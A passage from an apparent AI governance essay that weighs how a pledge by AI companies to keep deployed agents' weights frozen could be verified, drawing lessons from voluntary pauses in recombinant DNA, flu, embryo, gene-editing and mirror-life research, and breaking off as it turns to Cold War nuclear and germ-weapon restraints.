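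| No undeclared learning on chips that serve customers | Power probes | No published estimate | Seconds for an alarm, longer to investigate |
| No undeclared learning elsewhere in the company | Inspectors and employees | No published estimate | Unpredictable |

Outsiders can already run the output tests on many services without asking the company's permission. Attestation needs the company's cooperation, but the hardware for it is on sale. Power probes have worked only in experiments on single chips, and they would have to produce far fewer false alarms before anyone could use them across a data centre.

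With existing hardware, companies could therefore make a fairly verifiable promise about their public agents, as long as it covered adapters and other learned memory. Weekly audits would be frequent enough even for the strictest example in the game theory, where rivals had only two months to catch a breach. A promise about internal agents would depend much more on trust. It would be easier to believe if companies let inspectors in before rivals had reason to suspect them, because a company that waited until it was accused would have had time to remove the evidence.

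## How biologists paused work on recombinant DNA and on flu viruses

Biologists have twice voluntarily paused promising experiments without inspecting one another's laboratories. In 1974 they put off some work that joined DNA from different organisms. In 2012 flu researchers stopped trying to make bird flu spread more easily among mammals. No one is known to have broken either pause.

Two successes don't show how often such promises work, and there are few other cases to add. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, the Center on Long-Term Risk looked for cases where private actors had coordinated to make a technology safer with little help from government. It found only six that somewhat resembled AI development.

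Searches like this tend to find famous cases. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. Some decisions to hold back left no public record. Maas has since listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many need much more study. Undiscovered breaches could also make a pause look more successful than it was.

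Motives are also hard to determine. An inventor may give up a project because it is dangerous, costs too much or doesn't work, and only the first reason closely resembles keeping a promise. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to its list of cases, the group has investigated three: cooling the planet artificially, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

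Even these cases may not have involved real temptation. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. Korzekwa expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could. If so, AI companies would find restraint harder than these cases suggest.

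### What the 1974 letter asked scientists to put off

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different organisms into recombinant DNA. They usually put this DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium, often by attaching it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside the cell. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread.

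Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one such experiment, which would have put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. He did so after a biologist at another laboratory telephoned in 1971 to object. But according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were soon requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment, and Berg was shocked to learn of it.

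In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in a pause. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), listed two types of experiment to put off:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, or that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature.
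- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signers also asked scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. The pause therefore ruled out only specific paths, as the frozen-weights pledge does, and left much of the field open. It was easier to interpret than the pledge. A biologist could usually tell from the materials whether an experiment was on the list, but people can disagree about what the pledge means by "automatically".

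Some scientists gave up work they had already started. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, publicly promised to stop the type 1 experiments under way in his laboratory (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). But nobody had a product to sell yet, so in the short term the scientists lost mostly time and perhaps a chance to publish first.

Nobody had the job of checking that laboratories complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997) says only that there were no known violations.

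One reason to believe the good record is that scientists had little to gain from a secret breach. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, notes that scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it with enough evidence for others to confirm it. An academic who broke the pause would eventually have had to reveal the breach to benefit from it. An AI company could benefit from using a learning agent internally without telling anyone.

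### What replaced the pause

The letter also called for an international meeting. About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and reporters, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. By then the pause was losing support. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, said the pause should end without the detailed restrictions that one panel wanted. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in six months.

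The science had not changed much, but the participants agreed to let most work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Examples of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists could assess the hazards accurately and expected them to be slight | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
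| Low | The new organism was unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | Laboratory staff only, no drawing up liquids by mouth |
| Moderate | The result might well cause disease or damage the environment | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

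A few experiments stayed off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The weakened bacteria helped participants reach agreement. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, its escape would matter much less, and participants thought such strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Scientists who wanted to get back to work therefore had a reason to develop safety measures. But the strains were not ready when the pause ended, so participants were relying partly on progress they expected to make.

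The final vote was a hurried show of hands just before lunch. Only four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, both of whom had signed the original letter. Cohen objected to voting on the statement without seeing its exact wording.

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules almost immediately. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate grades for how well the bacteria were disabled. In an article on the development of human insulin, Johnson counts these guidelines as the end of a two-year moratorium, but the pause lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar.

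Most of the evidence that the risk was low came after that. Fredrickson writes that calculations at a 1977 conference in Falmouth led scientists to stop regarding the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* as a serious epidemic threat. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions.

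Impatience helped end the pause, but most of the restrictions that replaced it ended because scientists had continued their research and learned more. Fredrickson points out that some of the experiments people feared were also the ones that would show whether the fears were justified. Korzekwa describes the same problem in research on artificially cooling the planet, where opponents of experiments cite a lack of safety evidence that only experiments could provide. A frozen-weights pledge would avoid much of this problem, since companies could still study learning agents without deploying them.

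### Two breaches and a false alarm

The rules were harder to follow when laboratories were competing. In early 1977 several were racing to copy the gene for insulin, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had designed a convenient new plasmid called pBR322. The NIH committee provisionally approved it in January, but the rules required the NIH director to certify it before use. Axel Ullrich, a researcher newly arrived from Germany, heard of the approval through two telephone calls and started work before the plasmid was certified. A colleague used the same plasmid to copy a growth hormone gene.

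Cook-Deegan reports that Ullrich learned on February 4 that the plasmid was not certified, but he kept working and confirmed on March 2 that he had the rat insulin gene. The laboratory's leaders discussed the problem with an NIH deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. He then repeated the work with a certified but less safe plasmid. In May the laboratory announced its success without mentioning the breach.

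The public learned of it only on September 30, when *Science* published the story. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were by then asking how the group had finished so quickly, since a Harvard team was taking much longer on similar work. The story came out almost eight months after the laboratory first knew. In the earlier numerical example, companies in a prisoner's dilemma needed to catch a breach within six months.

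Detection was not the only weakness, because an NIH official had known about the breach since March. Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, and Cook-Deegan thinks the law might have been stricter if the breach had become public that spring. NIH was both the main funder of this research and its regulator. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had warned against making it the regulator, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. A frozen-weights pledge would need an auditor who had no stake in keeping a breach quiet.

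Another apparent violation turned out to be a false alarm. Charles Thomas of Harvard said openly that he thought the dangers were imaginary. An environmental group then found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators blamed bureaucratic confusion and found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules despite his doubts, but his recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months in the meantime.

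Cook-Deegan records only one deliberate breach. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline had told both patients, and collaborators abroad, that the treatment would not use it. Rumours spread among blood researchers, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story three months later. Cline resigned as department chair and lost several grants.

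Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them, as a scientist in China later did by producing gene-edited babies. One person's breach may be tolerable if it endangers only two patients. A breach by one company would be less tolerable if it could give that company a lasting lead and push its rivals to follow.

### Who was outside the agreement

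The NIH guidelines applied to research at institutions that took NIH money, so companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow them. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers generally followed them anyway. They may have done so partly out of self-interest, because a company hoping to sell a drug made by gene splicing needed the public and regulators to trust the method.

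The rules also fitted industry poorly. Companies needed to grow bacteria in volumes far larger than ten litres. According to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), work on human insulin, the technique's first commercial health product, began before federal guidelines for large-scale production existed. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* notes that the Asilomar ideas were meant for academic research and that standards for industry came later.

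This partly reflects who attended. Berg chose the participants, and only about half a dozen came from company laboratories. There were also few specialists in infectious disease. During the debate on plasmids, a British bacteriologist asked which members of the panel had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and the panelists admitted they had too little experience. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

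The meeting's small size probably made agreement easier, but those left out soon joined the argument. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that on the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, met to debate a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over the next few years. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg came to find the controversy "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response".

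### Why the first pause held

Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they were genuinely worried. The people most likely to catch something from a dangerous bacterium were the scientists themselves and their students, so many may have preferred to wait whatever their rivals did. A promise changes little when people would wait anyway. But worry can't explain everyone's behaviour, because some scientists had been planning the same experiments that Berg gave up, and others thought the danger was exaggerated.

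A better explanation for the sceptics is that they lost little by waiting. The pause was short, a meeting was already planned, and there was plenty of related work to do. Cook-Deegan compares it to racing drivers agreeing to "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", and doubts they would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. The San Francisco breach fits this view, since it happened when the same field was close to a great prize. Maas similarly finds that restraint came more easily when a technology offered no profit until it was finished. AI companies, by contrast, already sell each improvement as they make it.

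The field was also small, and its leaders had great influence. The committee behind the letter included several past or future Nobel laureates, and NIH paid for much of the research. A young scientist who defied them could have lost colleagues' respect and perhaps future grants. But reputation alone did not make the same community keep every promise. Around 1972 Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, shared samples of hybrid viruses with outside researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not honour it. That agreement was obscure and depended on each laboratory's own habits, while the 1974 pause was famous and had simpler terms.

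The remaining explanation is fear of government action, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among the conditions that favour self-governance. This fear seems to have mattered more at Asilomar than in the summer of 1974. On the third evening at Asilomar, lawyers described lawsuits and federal safety inspectors, and Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Later, researchers could see that a breach might bring a harsher law.

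The pauses probably held mainly because biologists lost little by waiting, and almost as much because the field was small. Neither factor would help a frozen-weights pledge much if learning agents became valuable. There are only a few leading AI companies, but they compete for customers as well as prestige, and they pay for most of their own research, so funders couldn't enforce the pledge by withholding grants.

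### Flu viruses and public money

The pause on flu research began after scientists had done the most controversial work. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each created a version of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team altered a bird flu virus and passed it from one ferret to another until it spread through the air. Kawaoka's team combined a bird flu gene with a human pandemic virus. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

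The teams said their results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape or that someone might copy them as weapons. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted a year and delayed further experiments, but the two papers reporting the first results were published during it.

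Breaking the flu pause was harder than breaking the 1974 pause, because few laboratories had the secure facilities and official permission to do the work. As in 1974, no special body watched for breaches. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their safety conditions. Laboratories in the US or with US funding had to wait for US rules. The researchers argued that nature might produce a similar virus and that the benefits of the work outweighed its risks.

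The pause in flu research gave governments time to decide how to oversee the work, but a virus that spread between ferrets was just as dangerous at the end of the year as at the start. With recombinant DNA, scientists found that their original fears were mostly mistaken. Research on learning agents could likewise reduce the original fears, or it could leave them in place. If it showed that drift was rare or easy to reverse, companies would have a good reason to end the pledge. If they ended it without such evidence, they might be doing so only because they were tired of waiting.

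The US government imposed the next pause. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. Officials asked scientists who already had grants, or who had private money, to stop voluntarily. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) mentions this pause among recent events that seemed to show scientists could not regulate themselves, but takes the early NIH guidelines as evidence that they can.

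A funder can easily enforce a funding halt on people who depend on its money, but it has little influence over anyone else. A halt also needs exceptions. Officials could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH soon let several projects continue, including studies to develop animals for testing MERS treatments. A frozen-weights pledge would probably need a similar procedure, for instance to let a company repair a dangerous fault quickly. Someone other than the company would have to approve the exceptions, or they could become so broad that the pledge had little effect.

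NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, with a government panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before they received money. By early 2019 officials had approved flu projects from both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The government had decided to judge such experiments one at a time, without having shown that all of them were safe. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that let companies release a learning agent, or each new version of it, only after an outside body had reviewed it.

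In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy, due within 120 days, was in place. Violators could lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years. The order also asked officials for a plan to cover research that the government does not fund. The 1976 NIH guidelines had left companies doing such research to comply voluntarily.

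## Limits on embryo research, gene-edited babies and mirror life

The pauses on recombinant DNA and flu research stopped work that biologists already knew how to do. Biologists have also set limits on work that nobody could do yet, and those limits are much easier to accept. An AI company that promises today not to sell agents that keep learning is in a similar position because such agents still work poorly, but the promise will be harder to keep once the agents work well.

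Three limits in biology give some idea of what happens then. Since 1990, UK law has forbidden scientists to grow human embryos for more than 14 days. The rule against making gene-edited babies depends partly on scientists' statements and partly on national laws, some of which predate today's editing tools. The newest limit, on building bacteria from mirror-image molecules, depends almost entirely on promises by researchers and funders.

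### A limit that nobody could reach

The 14-day limit goes back to a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which the UK government set up after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Its 1984 report proposed that researchers should not keep a human embryo growing past day 14. At about that age, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears where the body's main axis will form. After that, an embryo usually can no longer split into twins, so some people see the streak as the start of an individual.

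The committee could have defended a slightly different limit, but Warnock wanted one that was easy to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* recounts her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". A frozen-weights pledge could be almost as clear, since a hash shows whether a file of weights has changed, though finding every file would be harder.

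Scientists had a good reason to accept the limit, because the law that imposed it also allowed their research. Veitch reports in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that, before the law passed, ministers gave members of Parliament a choice between allowing experiments under strict limits and effectively banning them. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 allowed them under licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to the HFEA, research on an embryo must end at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

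The limit then spread. BBC Science Focus lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among the countries where it governs research, though in the United States it is a professional guideline, not a law.

For a long time the limit barely restricted scientists. When the UK adopted it, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days, as Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal to the public that some things are off limits to scientists. Scientists couldn't break the limit until they had the technology to reach it, so 26 years of compliance is very weak evidence of how well they would resist temptation.

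### What happened after 2016

The test of the limit began in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days and ending their experiments before they reached it. That December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, held a workshop on whether the law should change. Participants acknowledged that longer experiments could bring significant benefits, according to the Nuffield Foundation.

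In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories around the world, removed experiments beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It called for public discussion and said committees could approve such experiments where they had public support and were legal. The HFEA later proposed a new UK limit of 28 days.

By then the limit was restricting research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that laboratories could now keep embryos alive past 14 days, but the law requires them to destroy the embryos at that point. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the 28-day proposal, argues that the limit also deters projects that would end shortly before it. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* sets out the possible medical benefits of longer experiments, including fewer early miscarriages and better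 treatment or prevention of heart defects and spina bifida.

In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended raising the limit from 14 days to 30, which would require Parliament to act. Researchers could then study more of the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Those who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would make that limit a condition of the licence. The council consulted the public, including about 110 people at a citizens' summit. Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change.

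The law has therefore held for ten years since the limit began to matter, while the society loosened its voluntary guidelines after five. One comparison can't prove that laws last longer, but they might, because a professional society can revise its own guidelines, while changing the law requires a vote in Parliament, where opponents have a say. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) attributes the rule's success to its clarity, stability and the public trust it has earned.

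An AI company could revise a pledge to keep its models' weights frozen even more easily than a scientific society can revise its guidelines. It would face the most pressure to do so when its learning agents started to work well, and its own researchers would supply most of the evidence about the benefits. The company could make the pledge harder to weaken by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change and which outsiders would have to agree.

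### Embryo models

The limit also depends on what counts as an embryo. Scientists can now grow stem cells into models that resemble early human embryos without fertilising an egg. The UK's existing rules don't cover these models. In 2024, the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a voluntary code for this work.

The Nuffield Council supports the code but doubts it will be enough in the long run, since future models might develop features such as the capacity to feel pain. It also opposes treating the models as embryos, because a similar reading of the law in Australia has effectively halted the research there. It recommends that Parliament define models separately, ban implanting them in a person or an animal, and let regulators test lighter rules for the rest.

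Adapters and built-in memory modules raise the same problem of definition for a frozen-weights pledge. A pledge modeled on the council's approach might leave the broad category lightly restricted and ban the few uses that matter most. For example, a company might let a phone adapt to its owner's writing style but forbid lasting weight updates in any agent that can run code or spend money.

### One scientist breaks the rule on gene-edited babies

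CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair towards the sequence they want. In an adult patient the change normally stays in the treated tissue, but in an embryo it can reach every cell, including those that become eggs or sperm, so future generations may inherit it.

Editing mistakes are hard to find in advance because an edit often changes only some of an embryo's cells, or changes them in different ways, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a good result from those cells doesn't show that the rest are healthy.

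Some countries banned inherited changes to human genes long before CRISPR, as Germany did in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. The organisers named no one to decide when either condition was met, and their statement set no penalties.

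Many experts objected more to the timing than to the idea. In 2018 the Nuffield Council called heritable gene editing "morally permissible" if it were safe, BioEdge reported in *UK bioethics thinktank endorses germline modification*.

That November He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. *MIT Technology Review* had broken the story after finding the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Later press reports revealed that several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy beforehand, but none had spoken out publicly.

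He Jiankui's case supports the idea that scientists find it hard to benefit from a secret breach, because he wanted credit and planned to publish. But the world found out only after the births, when nobody could undo the edits. People who knew stayed silent, which suggests that colleagues may not report a breach. Some may have been unsure whom to tell, and a frozen-weights pledge could reduce that problem by naming an auditor in advance.

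A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The court also revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The charge was illegal medical practice, so the punishment came from the state, not from the scientists behind the 2015 statement.

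### Whether the breach weakened the rule

In *Nature* in March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on births from edited embryos. They included Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 pause, and two pioneers of CRISPR. They asked governments to agree not to allow any such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue during the moratorium.

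Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, did not sign. She thought the proposal largely repeated what scientists had been saying for years, and favoured strict regulation. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, argued for flexibility over hard rules. Someone willing to ignore the 2015 statement might also ignore a moratorium, unless governments turned it into law.

The breach seems to have strengthened the rule in the short run. It showed that scientists could go to prison for breaking the rule, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Nobody has publicly reported the birth of another gene-edited baby since. The organisers of the 2023 London summit repeated that neither the safety research nor the public debate was complete. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* describes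 a call in May 2025 for a ten-year global ban by three organisations of cell and gene therapy researchers and companies. Undark reports the organisations' estimate that fully understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade".

These companies were concerned about safety, but they also stood to benefit from the ban. Many of them edit the cells of living patients, and a scandal over gene-edited babies could damage the whole field. Early biotechnology companies were in a similar position when they voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines. An AI company with a profitable frozen product might likewise protect its reputation by supporting a pledge, as long as it did not expect learning agents to replace that product.

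But the breach also gave a precedent to people who wanted to proceed. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer quoted by Scientific American, says that some people took the twins' birth as a sign that embryo editing is safe, since nobody has reported any problems with their health. This evidence is weak because it comes from very few children, and Saha stresses that establishing safety requires following children for many years. If a company deployed a learning agent and no disaster followed early on, people could likewise conclude too soon that such agents are safe.

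Other laboratories had nothing to gain by copying He Jiankui, who lost his career and went to prison after creating gene-edited babies. Competitors would be much more tempted to copy an AI company that broke the pledge and won customers by doing so.

### Start-ups and investors

Investors now put more pressure on the rule than one scientist did. In 2025 several American start-ups announced or discussed plans to edit embryos. The largest known investment went to Preventive, which raised $30 million, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). KQED reports that Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, has said the company will not bring a baby to term until research shows the technique is safe.

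Two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed. They blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a *WIRED* article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. So their failure isn't evidence that the rule worked. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September 2026 the company was testing its methods on cells in New York.

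The medical market for edited embryos is small. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without it. Editing would most help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, though there may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common.

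Some entrepreneurs are therefore more interested in enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in California, Max Berry, a founder of Nucleostream, argued that parents would mainly want taller or smarter babies. Many experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that if it did work, many parents would use it reluctantly because other parents were doing so.

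US law still blocks trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering such trials. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year, and Manhattan Genomics had campaigned to revise it. Hurlbut thinks the clause has given people time to debate whether the halt should be permanent, but that the debate is far from over.

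Suppliers can also use contracts to impose a limit on firms that never promised to respect it. The Broad Institute, for example, licenses important gene-editing tools but forbids companies to use them to edit embryos for reproduction. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to host agents whose weights change in use, although anyone with enough chips could run such agents on their own hardware.

Companies can also go abroad. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and estimated that a well-funded team could probably do so in 12 to 24 months. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. AI companies could move even more easily, because customers can use an agent that runs on servers in another country.

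Restraint has already weakened in laboratory research on embryos. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, a more precise method than ordinary CRISPR, on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a researcher in California, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in US academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disputes that the study opens the way to enhancement. Most of the edited embryos contained a mixture of cells with different DNA, and some stopped developing, depending on how the team delivered the editing tool.

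UK researchers also reported base editing in embryos that month, to study early development. Newcastle University (2026) notes that UK law doesn't permit using the method to prevent inherited disease in children. Scientists in both countries are therefore getting better at a technique they aren't yet allowed to use to make babies. The line between research and pregnancy is clear and backed by law, but the informal understanding about which laboratory experiments to avoid was so vague that experts now disagree about whether anyone broke it.

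A frozen-weights pledge would draw its line in a similar place, between studying learning agents and deploying them, though internal deployment would blur it.

### Stopping before mirror life exists

Mirror life is the closest case in biology to stopping a line of work before anyone can complete it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

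The reversal could make such a bacterium very hard to stop. Immune systems recognise and break down invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and these defences might fail against reversed ones. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. A lack of usable food might limit its growth, because many nutrients also come in the wrong form for it. But some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no mirror form, and mirror cells with this ability might be dangerous if they escaped, according to a summary of expert discussions by the US National Academies.

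In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned of these dangers in the journal *Science*. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) calls the danger an existential risk to humanity. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even in a secure laboratory, unless there was "compelling evidence for reassurance".

Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up work on a mirror cell after studying the risks. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published at the time, explains that most scientists who had considered the matter had assumed mirror organisms would interact too little with ordinary life to do harm. They changed their minds after studying the question more closely.

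Their decision is better evidence of restraint than early compliance with the 14-day limit, because these scientists gave up something they had been trying to do. But few people had to give it up. The essay describes a small field with little funding, and estimates that the goal was decades away without faster progress in biology. A mirror bacterium also had no obvious customers.

So far the restraint seems to have held. People working on the problem wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still aiming to create mirror life. ECOticias reports that two science funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for such work. Such refusals matter most when a project is expensive and has no commercial backer.

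### Which earlier steps to stop

Scientists disagree much more about the research that leads towards a mirror bacterium. Some of it has valuable uses, and some doesn't involve mirror molecules.

| Research | Why scientists want it | How it could help to build a mirror bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror proteins and peptides | Drugs that last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions | Supplies some of the parts |
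| A mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins | Making long mirror proteins more easily | A mirror cell would need one to grow |
| An ordinary cell built from scratch | Understanding how cells work | Provides a design to copy in mirror form |

If scientists stopped only at the final step, they could leave a reckless group with little left to do. Stopping much earlier could mean losing useful medicines to prevent something that may never be possible. The signatories believed their proposal would have minimal impact on beneficial research, but *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that they gave little guidance on where acceptable research ends.

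Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks it is too early for a broad moratorium. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, published in April 2026, Zhu argues that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu's laboratory makes mirror molecules, so it could lose a lot from an early moratorium, but Zhu also knows better than most how difficult the remaining steps are. According to *Mirror Life* (2025), scientists also debated where to set limits on the research at meetings in Manchester and at the National Academies.

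In March 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing. BBC Science Focus reports that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, including some enzymes. The board called for a global forum to decide the limits. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection might help after an escape, but it would not reveal a laboratory's work towards a mirror cell until the laboratory had made one.

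Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, describes this problem to Undark as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a society can easily redirect it but knows too little to choose well. By the time it knows more, people may depend on the technology and resist change. Zhu emphasises how little scientists know, but the warning's signatories want to act while few people have anything to lose.

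AI companies face the same choice with a frozen-weights pledge, but they would have less warning of a breach. Cursor already retrains its coding model every few hours. Because the pledge allows research on learning agents, a signatory could have a working one ready and break its promise within days. Promising to stop the research too would give rivals more warning, but it would block the studies that could show whether learning agents are safe.

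A frozen-weights pledge could usefully adopt a rule from the mirror-life warning, that whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. A company would have to show that its learning agents stayed safe over months of use before releasing them. The rule would work only if someone other than the company judged the evidence. The UK has a regulator to do this for embryo research, but there is no equivalent for mirror life or for agents that keep learning.

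## Nuclear tests and germ weapons, with and without monitoring

The biologists' pauses depended mostly on trust, so they provide little evidence of how much monitoring adds to a promise. Two Cold War restraints provide a closer test. Instruments can often detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a country can develop germ weapons in a building that looks like a vaccine factory. The Soviet Union promised restraint in both fields, but it openly broke its promise on nuclear tests and secretly broke the one on germ weapons.

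### An unwritten halt to nuclear tests

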